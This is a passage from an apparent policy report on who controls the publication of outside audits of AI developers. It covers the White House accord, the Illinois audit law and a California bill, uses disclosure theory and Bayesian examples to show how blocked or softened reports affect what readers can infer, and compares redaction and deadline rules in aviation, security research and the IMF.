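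The access also let METR compare Anthropic's public and private accounts of its own progress. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic said AI had significantly sped up its research but had not doubled the pace. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR found a central estimate of just below a factor of two in the private version. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

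Anthropic's public wording was consistent with its central estimate but left out how close that estimate was to the threshold. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reported that METR judged that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration". Checking the marked redactions would not have caught this, because the problem was in a sentence Anthropic published. METR caught it by reading both versions, and Anthropic did not stop METR from telling the public.

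McCandlish said that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its speed within weeks and was still considering whether the redactions were justified. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but thought the assessment was worth accepting them. He supported the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic and read the full report.

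## Who would release the reports in planned audits of AI developers

METR negotiated its right to publish with one developer at a time, but broader arrangements are planned. In July 2026 Illinois enacted a law that requires yearly audits of the largest AI developers from 2028. In September six companies promised the White House that each would bring in an outside auditor or evaluator. Both arrangements leave the audited company with a good deal of control over what the public reads. Under the White House plan, the auditor reports to a committee of the company's board. Illinois requires the company to publish the report within 30 days but lets it choose what to cut.

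*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a whole system of audits for AI developers. *AB 1405* (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025) analyses a bill that would set rules for AI auditors. The table compares these two texts with the previous two on five questions.

| Arrangement | Who gets the full report? | Who decides on cuts? | On what grounds? | Published by when? | Does the public learn of the audit? |
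|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord (voluntary) | A committee of the company's board | None reported | None reported | None reported | No such duty reported |
| Researchers' proposal | The board, executives and sometimes regulators | Auditors and companies | Protecting sensitive information | No date in the executive summary | Yes, if they publish a summary or redacted version |
| Illinois Act (law) | The company | The company | Trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety, national security or another law | 30 days after the company receives the report | Yes |
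| California AB 1405 (bill, as introduced) | The company | The company, by refusing written authorisation | Any confidential information | No date in the committee's summary | No such duty in the committee's summary |

"None reported" means that press accounts of the accord mention no such term. California's and New York's existing laws on advanced AI are not in the table because they don't appear to require audits.

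### The White House accord

President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

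The companies promised four layers of protection. They will monitor what their models can do and whether the models behave as intended. An internal team will check that this monitoring works, and an external auditor or evaluator will assess the same safeguards. An independent board committee will receive the internal and external auditors' reports and make sure that the company fixes any problems.

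The passages of the accord that IANS quotes or summarises in *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* do not oblige a company to publish an auditor's report, send it to a government agency or name the auditor. Yet one stated aim is to give "the public confidence that the technology is operating as intended". If the report goes only to the board, the public will have to rely on what the company chooses to tell it.

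The accord set no dates, but in early December the White House published five commitments with deadlines, listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. The roadmap is the only one of the five items that a company has to announce.

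The auditors have no deadline. An auditor hired at the end of December would have a month before the board committee's first meeting, and the company might still be writing the standards the auditor is supposed to check. The first board reviews will therefore probably rely mostly on reports from the companies' own staff.

The companies can also choose the auditor and the method. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not establish a common auditor or testing method, and that the companies will meet regularly to develop standards. A company could say it had kept its promise after commissioning either a six-month examination of its research operations or a two-week check of its password rules.

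Two people in the audit business have criticised this gap. Desai (2026), whose firm sells accredited AI assurance, objected in *Schellman CEO* that the accord does not define who is qualified to do the assessments, what makes an assessor independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. She warned that a narrow scope could lead customers to mistake limited findings for a broad endorsement, and said assessors need to be able to report problems without pressure to soften their conclusions. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary linked to the audit firm A-LIGN, also calls for rules, partly to stop careless auditors from undercutting careful ones.

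Both firms could profit from the rules they want, since requiring accreditation would send work to companies that already have it. Their proposed remedies therefore deserve close examination, but it is easy to confirm from other accounts of the accord that the definitions are missing. Desai's proposals would also do more for a company's business partners than for everyone else. She wants reports to state their scope, limits and material findings so that boards, regulators and customers can understand them, but she does not mention the general public.

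An audit's scope deserves as much attention as the report's text, because a company can set the scope before the auditor has found anything. For example, a developer that suspects its defences against misuse in biology are weak can hire an auditor to examine only cybersecurity, then publish the honest, favourable report in full. The public would learn nothing about the weakness, even though nobody had delayed, cut or softened a finding.

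A separate federal programme may be equally private. In June 2026 Trump ordered officials to draw up a framework for voluntary government reviews of advanced models. They finished it by the 1 August deadline, but the White House would not say whether it would publish it, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. Without seeing the framework, outsiders can't tell what a company agrees to when it submits a model for review, or what it may keep confidential afterwards.

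### A proposal for standard audits

Brundage and colleagues wrote their proposal eight months before the accord. They define frontier AI auditing as rigorous outside verification of developers' safety and security claims, and evaluation of their systems and practices, based on deep and secure access to non-public information. The lead author works at AVERI, an institute that promotes such audits. Some co-authors come from organisations that evaluate, certify or insure AI systems and could gain work if companies adopted the plan. The listed authors do not necessarily agree with every claim in the paper.

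The paper starts from a problem that also arose in METR's dealings with OpenAI and Anthropic. When an assessment uses non-public information, developers "can substantially influence" its "timing, scope, and publication". Outsiders may not be able to tell whether a negative finding was softened or withheld.

The researchers would give every report the same structure, covering its scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. Boards, executives and, in some cases, regulators would receive the full text. Auditors and companies could publish a summary or a redacted version for everyone else. The researchers' executive summary allows this publication but does not require it, and it does not explain who would decide if the auditor wanted to publish a sentence and the company did not.

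Even so, a fixed structure would make some omissions easier to notice. A company that published the conclusions but cut all the reasoning would leave an empty heading. Readers of a heavily redacted report could also learn from the stated level of assurance how much the auditor took on trust. The proposal has four such levels. At the lower ones, auditors rely more on information from the company, and at the highest they could rule out significant deception. The first level matches the best current practice. The researchers recommend the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers and consider the top two not yet feasible.

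The researchers warn that a correct audit conclusion can become misleading in some respects within days or weeks because AI systems change so often. They therefore want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse automatically when those conditions change. A month's delay in publication would hardly matter for an audit of a road-building programme, but if findings about AI systems age that fast, it could leave the public reading about a system that the company has since changed.

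The proposal addresses pressure on auditors in several ways:

- auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships with the companies they examine;
- standard terms of engagement would stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor;
- people moving between a developer and an auditor, in either direction, would have to wait before starting the new job;
- a non-profit body would oversee the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation, much as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board supervises the auditors of companies listed on US stock exchanges.

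Standard contract terms could do the most to limit developers' control over audit reports. At present, a developer that wants a right of veto can look for an auditor willing to grant one, and an auditor that refuses may lose the job to a competitor. If every contract had the same publication clause, developers would gain nothing by looking. The clause would have to protect publication, because a standard clause that included a veto would let every developer block its report.

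Companies would still see their audits before publication. The researchers want them to have structured opportunities to correct factual errors without unduly influencing the conclusions. British departments' negotiations over balance and completeness show how hard it is to allow corrections without such influence.

### The Illinois audit law

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* on 6 July 2026. Its audit rules apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and earned over $500 million in the previous year, counting their affiliates. Each of these companies must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later.

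The auditor checks whether the company has substantially complied with the Act's safety planning rules. These rules require the company to write, publish and follow its own framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon. The audit therefore mostly tests whether the company did what it said it would do. A company with a modest framework could pass more easily than one with an ambitious one, and a pass would not mean that a company's models were safe.

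The auditor has a right to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of documents the company has published. This is a stronger position than METR's. In return, the company may restrict note-taking and copying, require the auditor to read documents on company premises, and impose confidentiality requirements.

Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must post a high-level summary of the findings on its website, along with a copy of the report "with appropriate redactions". The Act allows redactions that are "necessary to protect" the company's trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The company must describe "the character and justification of the redaction" as far as those concerns permit.

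These grounds are narrower than those in the Australian law that Thales used, because the commercial ground covers only trade secrets. The Illinois General Assembly seems to have chosen this limit on purpose, because it let companies restrict how auditors handle "confidential business information" but left that phrase out of the redaction clause. A finding that a safety team had too few staff might be embarrassing and confidential, but it would be hard to call it a trade secret.

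The company applies these tests to a report about itself, which is the weak point. The state's emergency management agency and its attorney general receive only the redacted copy, and if they ask for access to the report, the company can still make the permitted cuts. No clause requires the company to give them an unredacted copy, though lawmakers evidently expected that officials might sometimes obtain one, because the Act exempts such copies from freedom-of-information requests. In the Hawkei case, by contrast, ministers could read the missing conclusion.

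If officials cannot see a passage, they will struggle to judge whether removing it was necessary. Only the attorney general can enforce the Act, and the penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For the smallest company the law covers, $1 million is at most 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue. A company might accept that penalty to hide a very damaging finding, although a lawsuit would also draw attention to the removal.

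Other provisions could expose a dishonest redaction. The company must keep the unredacted report while the model is in use and for five years afterwards, so the evidence should still exist if the matter reaches court. It must not make materially misleading statements about its compliance with its framework, which should discourage it from posting a favorable summary of a critical report. Employees responsible for handling serious safety incidents can report violations to the attorney general, and the company must not retaliate against them.

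The auditor would be best placed to judge whether a redaction distorts the report, but the Act gives the auditor no role in redaction and no express right to comment on it publicly. Anthropic asked METR for that kind of comment on its risk reports. An Illinois auditor bound by strict confidentiality requirements might have to stay silent about a misleading redaction.

The 30-day limit also has a gap. It begins when the company receives the report, but the Act sets no deadline for the auditor to finish and no rules about drafts. A company could spend months disputing a draft before formally receiving the report. It might persuade the auditor to drop a criticism, and the published report would not have to mention the change. The duty to hire an auditor each year puts some pressure on this process but does not set a date for finishing it.

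Large developers were surprisingly willing to accept the law. Anthropic supported it and sent representatives to the signing, according to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* reported that OpenAI called it one of the country's strongest AI safety laws. The developers may approve of the law, but it also requires less of them than a rule giving the auditor or the state control over the reports' text would.

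TechNet, an industry group, objected that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations". Deciding whether a company has "substantially" complied with its own plan does require some judgement, and readers can assess that judgement only if they know the auditor's reasoning. TechNet's objection would be more justified if redactions removed the reasoning and left only the verdict.

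### Laws without audits, and a California bill

Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) compares the Illinois Act with the two laws it was modeled on: California's SB 53 (in force since January 2026) and New York's RAISE Act (effective January 2027). The law firm found no audit requirement in the California or New York law. Both require large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but these descriptions are the companies' own accounts of their policies. WTOP News, however, reported that New York requires one audit when a developer first becomes large enough to fall under the law. Latham & Watkins' account is probably more reliable because the firm compared the laws provision by provision.

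The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also relies heavily on documents that developers write. Companies that sign this voluntary code send reports on their riskiest models directly to a regulator, the EU's AI Office. A separate EU law, the Digital Services Act, requires outside audits of large online platforms.

As introduced in February 2025, California's AB 1405 would apply when another state law called for an independent audit of an AI system, but would not require any audits itself. Auditors would have to enrol with a state agency, which would publish their contact details, qualifications and working methods. They could not have a financial interest in a company they audited beyond what the audit required, or take a job there for 12 months afterwards.

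According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, under the bill the auditor would give the report to the audited company and could disclose confidential information about the company only with its written authorisation or under listed exceptions. These include a subpoena, an official inquiry by a state or federal regulator, and professional consultation with another enrolled auditor. Nobody could use the bill to withhold a finding from a regulator who asked for it, but the regulator would have to know enough to ask. An auditor who discovered a serious danger would have no general permission to warn the public.

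Rules about auditors' independence can leave the company in control of the report, as they do in AB 1405. Even if an auditor under the bill were honest, qualified and free of conflicts of interest, the public might never see the findings. Illinois's publication duty partly solves this problem, but only for the companies and subjects its law covers.

A federal law could eventually replace the Illinois rules in practice. The White House accord states that turning its promises into law may make sense over time, and Illinois lets companies follow a federal standard instead of its own if the state designates that standard as equivalent. To qualify, the federal standard would have to require independent audits under "substantially equivalent" or stricter rules. If Congress adopted the accord's system of reports to the board, Illinois would have to decide whether an audit that nobody has to publish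 could qualify.

### The case for private reports and the case against

A company that admits an auditor voluntarily can also limit what the auditor sees. If it expects every finding to be published, it may offer a few prepared documents and no interviews. METR might have learned much less about Anthropic if it had not accepted redactions. This argument is stronger for the voluntary accord than for Illinois, where auditors will have a legal right to the materials they need.

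Private reports can also be blunter. An employee may tell an auditor that managers ignored a warning, provided the quotation will not appear online. The auditor can then tell the board plainly, without first corresponding with the lawyers of everyone involved. The board committee also has the authority to act on the information.

Security is the clearest reason to withhold details, at least until the developer has fixed a weakness. Brundage and colleagues argue that many safety details are legitimately confidential and need experts to interpret them. They note that companies already share sensitive information under controlled terms with financial auditors, possible buyers, product-testing laboratories and penetration testers, who break into a client's systems to find weaknesses.

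But these precedents differ in what outsiders learn. A penetration tester normally reports only to the client, because the client wants to fix its own systems. The auditor of a listed company keeps the working papers private but signs an opinion that investors can read, because the audit is partly for their benefit. The accord's signatories say they want to reassure the public, which is closer to the purpose of a company audit, but the reported terms are closer to those of a penetration test.

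The main objection to private reports is that most of the risk falls on people who cannot read them. The Illinois law concerns disasters that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Most of the victims would have no connection to the company. A board choosing between delaying a profitable model and accepting some risk to strangers has a financial reason to accept the risk, and those strangers cannot object if the auditor's report is secret.

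Secrecy also lets a company advertise good audit results without disclosing bad ones. It can replace an auditor whose findings it disliked, and outsiders may not know that there was a disagreement. Illinois forbids companies to tie an auditor's pay to the results, but its audit rules do not stop them from hiring a more agreeable auditor the following year. The public could, however, compare the two reports.

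The reasons for secrecy apply much more strongly to the details of an audit than to its main facts. Naming the auditor, the subjects examined and the date would rarely help an attacker or a competitor. The overall conclusion is more sensitive, because news that a company's defences are inadequate could invite an attack even without a technical explanation. This risk can justify withholding the conclusion while the company makes repairs, but it is a weaker reason for secrecy after the repairs are complete or when the company has decided not to make them.

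## What a reader can infer when reports can be blocked or softened

If a company publishes no audit report, outsiders have to judge whether it is hiding a bad result or was never audited. Economists studied a similar problem in the 1980s, in markets where sellers know more about their goods than buyers do. Their work, known as disclosure theory, helps explain when readers should treat a missing report as bad news.

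### When silence looks bad

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) uses the example of a seller with a box that can hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many are inside, and buyers know that the seller knows. The seller cannot lie, but can say nothing or something vague, such as "at least three". Grossman argues that buyers should assume a silent seller's box is empty, because a seller with three apples could have earned more by saying so. Buyers will therefore pay only for the lowest number consistent with the seller's statement, so the seller does best by giving the true number.

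*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reaches the same result for a salesman who can conceal facts about a product but cannot misreport them. Buyers respond with what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", assuming that any fact the salesman withholds is very unfavourable.

If an audited developer can block a report but not rewrite it, readers who know the audit took place have reason to be suspicious when nothing is published, because a developer with a clean report would normally want people to see it. In Britain in 2019, politicians knew that a finished report on Russia had not been published, and this added to suspicion of the government, whether or not the contents justified it.

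This reasoning works only if buyers know that the seller has something to disclose. Milgrom pointed out that the model in effect lets buyers check even the claim "I have reported everything I know", and did not explore the harder case where they can't. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) examines that case for company managers, who may hold information that would move the share price, such as earnings forecasts. Investors cannot tell whether a silent manager is hiding a bad forecast or has none. *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (1988) shows mathematically that this uncertainty leads managers to disclose some of what they know and withhold the rest.

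Grossman's apple example can be used to calculate how much the uncertainty helps a seller with few apples. Suppose every number of apples is equally likely, and only half of the sellers know what is in their boxes. Those who don't know have to stay silent, and their boxes hold 50 apples on average. A seller who knows that a box holds fewer than about 41 apples then does best by staying silent too. Out of 200 sellers, 100 are silent because they don't know and about 41 because they do, and these 141 boxes hold about 41 apples on average. Buyers will therefore pay a silent seller for about 41 apples, even if the box holds only 5.

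If nine sellers in ten knew their number, a silent seller would be paid for only about 24 apples. Dye found a related effect in *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, where some investors can learn whether a firm has information. The more likely they are to learn this, the worse the news has to be before the firm withholds it.

### Blocked reports

As an invented example, suppose that 20 per cent of AI developers are unsafe. Auditors write an adverse report on 90 per cent of unsafe developers and, by mistake, on 10 per cent of safe ones. Developers block 75 per cent of the adverse reports, as some contracts would allow, and publish all the clean ones.

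Bayes' rule gives the chance that a developer is unsafe in light of some piece of evidence. It divides the number of unsafe developers for which readers would see that evidence by the number of all developers for which they would see it. Of 1,000 audited developers:

- 200 are unsafe, and 180 of them get adverse reports (90 per cent of 200);
- 800 are safe, and 80 of them get adverse reports (10 per cent of 800);
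- the unsafe developers block 135 reports (75 per cent of 180) and the safe ones block 60 (75 per cent of 80).

If readers know that all 1,000 had an audit, they see 195 silent developers, of which 135 are unsafe:

P(unsafe, given silence) = 135 ÷ (135 + 60) = 135 ÷ 195 ≈ 69 per cent

Readers who see a published adverse report arrive at the same 69 per cent (180 ÷ 260). A developer therefore gains nothing by blocking a report if readers know about the audit and reason correctly.

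Now add 1,000 developers that nobody audited, of which 200 are again unsafe, and suppose that readers cannot tell who had an audit. There are now 1,195 silent developers, and 335 of them are unsafe:

P(unsafe, given silence) = (135 + 200) ÷ (195 + 1,000) = 335 ÷ 1,195 ≈ 28 per cent

Readers started at 20 per cent, so the silence should barely worry them. The developers with blocked reports are now a small part of a large group, most of which had no report to publish. The result depends heavily on how common audits are:

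| Share of developers audited | Chance that a silent developer is unsafe |
|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 21 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 28 per cent |
| 90 per cent | 51 per cent |
| 100 per cent | 69 per cent |

An auditor may be allowed to announce that an audit is under way, as METR was during its reviews of Anthropic's reports. Such an announcement puts readers in the position described in the bottom row for that developer, without revealing any findings.

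In this example, blocking does not make the published reports less reliable. Of the 740 developers with clean reports, 20 (2.7 per cent) are unsafe. Of the 65 with published adverse reports, 45 are unsafe, again 69 per cent.

### Softened reports

Grossman and Milgrom both rule out false statements, so their models do not cover softening. Bayes' rule does. Suppose that developers can no longer block reports but can get half of the adverse ones turned into clean ones. Of the 260 adverse reports, 130 become clean, 90 of them on unsafe developers and 40 on safe ones. They join the 740 reports that were clean from the start:

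Without softening: P(unsafe, given a clean report) = 20 ÷ 740 ≈ 2.7 per cent

With softening: P(unsafe, given a clean report) = (20 + 90) ÷ (740 + 130) = 110 ÷ 870 ≈ 12.6 per cent

The risk that remains after a clean report is now nearly five times as high. Softening makes published reports less informative, whereas blocking leaves them informative but makes a missing report hard to interpret. If developers could soften every adverse report, all 1,000 would have clean reports, and readers would be back at the 20 per cent risk they started with.

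Readers can make this correction only if they know roughly how much softening occurs, and softening often leaves no trace. Those who take a clean report at face value will continue to estimate the risk at 2.7 per cent. Those who make the correction will trust safe developers less. A customer who accepts a risk of up to 10 per cent would buy from any developer with a clean report before making the correction, but should buy from none of them after it, including the 720 safe developers whose reports needed no softening.

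### Counting the decisions made during a delay

While a company holds up a report, readers are no better informed than if it had blocked the report. The harm depends on what they decide in the meantime. Suppose ten hospitals a month decide whether to buy a developer's model, which the developer will replace after nine months. An adverse report published at the launch could inform all 90 decisions. If clearance takes one month, hospitals make 10 of those decisions without the report. If it takes six months, they make 60 without it, or two thirds. After nine months, the developer can let the auditor publish the full report without losing any sales of that model.

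The delay matters more to some hospitals than to others. It does not affect a hospital that would refuse a model at a 20 per cent risk. But a hospital that would accept a 20 per cent risk and not a 69 per cent risk may buy a model it would have rejected without the delay. Some decisions also matter more than others. Delhi's voters made only one choice while the audit reports were unavailable, but it determined who would govern the city.

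A delay can be a warning if clean reports normally come out quickly. If readers know that an audit took place and that every clean report appears within a month, a developer with no published report in the second month has a 69 per cent chance of being unsafe. The warning is weaker if clean reports are often late too. If a tenth of them are also held up in review, that adds 74 developers without a published report, only 2 of them unsafe, and the chance falls to 137 ÷ 269, or 51 per cent. The Pentagon returned its comments late so often that a late GAO report gave readers little reason to suspect damaging findings.

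### Where the example's assumptions fail

Nobody knows what share of AI developers are unsafe, and there is no agreed definition of "unsafe". If the share were 5 per cent instead of 20, silence after a known audit would imply a 32 per cent chance that the developer was unsafe, because most adverse reports would be false alarms. The direction of these results is more reliable than the percentages.

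The example also assumes that safe and unsafe developers block the same share of their adverse reports. In practice, a developer may try harder to block a report that is right than one it can refute. Suppose that unsafe developers block 90 per cent of their adverse reports and safe ones only 30 per cent. The chance that a developer is unsafe is then 87 per cent if a known audit is followed by silence (162 ÷ 186), but only 24 per cent if an adverse report is published (18 ÷ 74). Such blocking distorts the published reports too, because most of the adverse ones are mistaken.

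Disclosure theory also assumes that companies lose nothing by publishing good news. But a clean audit report may contain trade secrets, and a company may prefer to keep all its reports private so that it never has to explain a missing one. If every developer did this, the lack of a published report would leave readers' estimate at 20 per cent, even if they knew about every audit. The White House accord could lead to this, since the auditors will report to a committee of each company's board.

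Readers may be less suspicious of silence than the theory requires. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) ran laboratory experiments in which one player knew a fact and could choose whether to reveal it to another. The informed players revealed good news and withheld bad news, and many of the others were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. People who read real audits seldom get such feedback, because they rarely learn what a blocked report said. In an earlier version of the study, Jin, Luca and Martin (2015) found that uninformed players drew better conclusions when they knew how often informed players disclosed each level of quality.

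### Auditors who censor themselves

Another assumption is that auditors write the same report regardless of the developer's power over it. Suppose an auditor has found a serious fault and can describe it bluntly or mildly. The blunt report would give the public 10 units of useful information and the mild one 4. The developer would always let the mild report through but would block the blunt one with probability *v*, so writing the blunt report would give the public 10 × (1 − *v*) units on average. When *v* is above 60 per cent, that is less than 4, and even an auditor who cares only about informing the public will write the mild report.

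If auditors have learned what a company will accept and write their reports accordingly, the company never has to use its veto. An outsider who finds that it has blocked no reports therefore cannot tell whether it tolerates criticism or its auditors have avoided findings it would block.

An auditor who wants to be invited back will give in sooner. Suppose that next year's audit is also worth 10 units to the auditor, whose chance of getting it is 90 per cent after a mild report and 40 per cent after a blunt one, published or not. If the chance of a veto is only 20 per cent:

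Blunt report: 10 × 0.8 + 10 × 0.4 = 12

Mild report: 4 + 10 × 0.9 = 13

The auditor writes the mild report without the developer having to threaten anyone or ask for changes. Neither pressure alone would have been enough. Without the veto, the blunt report would have been worth 14 and the mild one 13. Without concern for next year, the blunt report would have been worth 8 and the mild one 4.

A self-censored report affects readers in the same way as any other softened report. The model leaves out reasons for auditors to be blunt, such as professional pride and the damage to their reputation if the fault is discovered later. In the example, if such reasons lowered the auditor's payoff from writing mildly by more than one unit, the auditor would write bluntly instead. National audit offices also have less to fear, since most do not need an invitation to audit.

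### Gujarat's pollution audits

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested what happens when auditors no longer depend on the audited party for work. From 1996, the state required factories with high pollution potential to hire private auditors, who were supposed to measure the factories' emissions three times a year. Auditors and factories said a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees ($200 to $300), less than the measurements alone would cost. An auditor could attract business by building a reputation for leniency.

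Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to change this system for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random, in 2009 and 2010. For those plants:

- the researchers assigned the auditors at random;
- a central fund paid the auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, compared with the average of about 24,000 that other plants reported paying;
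- independent engineering colleges repeated 20 per cent of the readings, without warning;
- in the second year, the auditors' pay ranged from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on how closely their readings matched the repeat measurements.

Late in the second year, the researchers also had the colleges check some of the plants that still chose their own auditors. These auditors had reported 93 per cent of the plants as within the limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, and most of their readings were just below it. The colleges found 59 per cent of the plants above it. Across all pollutants, about 85 per cent of the auditors' readings met the standard, compared with about 56 per cent of the colleges' readings.

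If the colleges' readings were correct, at least a third of the auditors' clean readings were false (29 ÷ 85). Before seeing an audit, the regulator could have assumed a 44 per cent chance that a reading broke the standard. A clean reading reduced that chance to 34 per cent at best, so it gave the regulator little information.

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported higher pollution at plants that had not hired them than at plants that had. The improvement therefore did not come simply from using more honest firms.

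Average pollution from the plants also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations, or 28 per cent according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by the research network behind the experiment. The reduction came mainly from the dirtiest plants. Its size is less certain than the change in reporting, because a few plants in the comparison group had extremely high readings. When Duflo and colleagues capped those readings, which they thought were genuine, the estimate fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

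The experiment cannot show which change mattered most, because the researchers introduced them as a package. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but it began at the same time at all the plants in the new system. The higher fee may have mattered too, since it covered the cost of the work.

This tested a different kind of control from clearance. The factories had chosen and paid their auditors, but they had no formal power to withhold or edit a finished report, which the auditors had to submit to both the factory and the regulator by 15 February. The results support the part of the self-censorship model about being hired again, but they provide no estimate of a veto's effect. A developer with a randomly assigned auditor could still block the report if its contract allowed that.

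The experiment's new system also made no clear difference to the number of missing reports. In each year, around 30 per cent of the plants filed none, usually claiming that the rules did not apply to them. Some of these claims were probably true, so the regulator faced the problem that Dye described. It could not tell from a missing report alone whether a plant was exempt or had something to hide.

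Gujarat's regulator approved the reforms in 2012 but needed the state High Court's consent, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019). The regulator introduced fixed fees and random assignment in 2015. J-PAL explains that the assignment software gives neither officials nor auditors any choice over who audits whom. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* reports that India's national environmental audit rules, issued in August 2025, also provide for random assignment.

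But Gujarat had not introduced the repeat measurements by 2019, and officials were checking the audit reports instead. 3ie suggested that a lack of money or staff, or the influence of existing auditors, might explain this. Duflo and colleagues had warned that without repeat measurements, side payments from the plants could easily undermine the higher fees. An auditor who expects no repeat measurement can also save money by inventing the readings, even if the plant had no say in appointing the auditor.

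## Rules that make clearance neutral or fix it in advance

Gujarat's reforms changed who chooses the auditor, while rules in other fields limit what the audited party can do to a finished report. Aviation investigators and software security researchers work to fixed deadlines. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the European Union restrict the reasons for removing a passage, and the United States has a panel that can overrule an agency's decision to keep information secret.

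### Deadlines that do not wait for a reply

The country where an aircraft crashes normally investigates the accident. Its findings may embarrass the airline, the manufacturer or the regulators who supervised them, often in other countries. Under ICAO's *Annex 13* (2024), the part of the international aviation convention that covers accident investigation, the investigators send those countries a draft report and invite "significant and substantiated comments". Airlines and manufacturers can comment through their governments.

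Countries usually have 30 days to comment, and the investigators must extend this to 60 if a country says it needs longer. An amendment in November 2024 shortened the usual period, according to EU Monitor. The investigators either work the substance of a comment into the report or, if the country prefers, print the comment as an appendix. The appendix may include only technical points on which the two sides could not agree.

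Under Annex 13, if no comments arrive in time, the investigators must issue the report without them, unless the countries have agreed on a further extension. GAO, by contrast, has often waited for the Pentagon's late comments.

The annex also requires the investigating country to publish the final report within 12 months if possible, and otherwise to issue a progress statement on each anniversary of the accident. If neither appears within a reasonable time, another country that took part in the investigation may ask for permission to publish the safety issues itself. If it gets no answer within 30 days, it should publish them. Under a rule like this, Boris Johnson could not have delayed the Russia report simply by not replying, though he could still have refused permission.

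Compliance is poor. In IFALPA's *Publication of Final Reports* (2025), seven aviation bodies, including associations of airlines, pilots and air traffic controllers, reported that investigations of only 140 of the 268 accidents from 2018 to 2023 were complete by the end of June 2024. This slightly understates compliance, because some of the 2023 accidents were less than a year old. A second database, which also covers serious incidents, had final reports for 160 of 448 cases from 2018 to 2022. The seven bodies also complained that many anniversary statements add little to the preliminary report.

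These figures do not show why the reports are missing, and a small country may lack investigators. But only the countries that comment face a strict deadline. The 12-month target contains the words "if possible", and it applies to a government whose own airport or controllers may have contributed to the crash.

Project Zero, a team of security analysts at Google, has a simpler deadline and much more control over it. The team looks for flaws that attackers could exploit in widely used software. According to Google Project Zero (2019), the team sends the software's maker a detailed technical description of the flaw, which starts a 90-day clock. If the maker releases a fix in time, the team publishes the description 30 days after the fix. If not, it publishes the description at the deadline anyway. According to ITPro's *Google's Project Zero trials 120 day disclosure window for new software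 flaws*, the additional 30 days give users time to install a fix before attackers can read how to exploit the flaw.

By 2020, makers were fixing 97.7 per cent of the flaws under this policy, according to the team's figures, reported by Security Magazine. Without a comparison group, it is unclear how much of this is due to the policy, since companies have other reasons to repair their products. Still, the team has seldom had to publish an unrepaired flaw.

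In July 2025 Google Project Zero began a trial in which it announces each report within about a week of sending it. The announcement names the maker, the product and the deadline, but does not describe the flaw. Schneier (2025), in *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, had mixed feelings about the change. Willis (2025), who introduced the trial, was concerned about chips and other components, because a fix can take a long time to get from the supplier to the company that sells the finished device. In early November 2026 the team's public log, *Reporting Transparency*, listed a flaw in Apple's macOS that it had reported on 30 October, with a deadline of 28 January 2027. Anyone can check whether Project Zero keeps to that deadline.

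Such an announcement would prevent a company that blocked an audit report from passing as one that was never audited. But Project Zero can set its own terms because it can obtain the products it studies without the maker's help. An evaluator who needs a developer's internal records has to get the deadline into the contract before the work starts.

### Closed lists of permitted cuts

The IMF lends to governments and regularly reviews its members' economies. Its reports can alarm investors, so governments have both good and bad reasons to want passages removed. According to the IMF's *2024 Review of the Fund's Transparency Policy and Open Archives Policy* (2024), only two kinds of information may be removed: facts that could disturb markets, and policy plans the government has not yet announced.

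Both grounds have strict tests, and neither covers information that is already public. A market-sensitive passage must matter in the near term and be specific enough to create a clear risk of a disruptive reaction. A passage about policy must contain operational details whose early release would seriously undermine the government's ability to carry it out. By contrast, the Australian law behind the Hawkei certificate ends its list of grounds with any other reason the government could give a court for withholding information.

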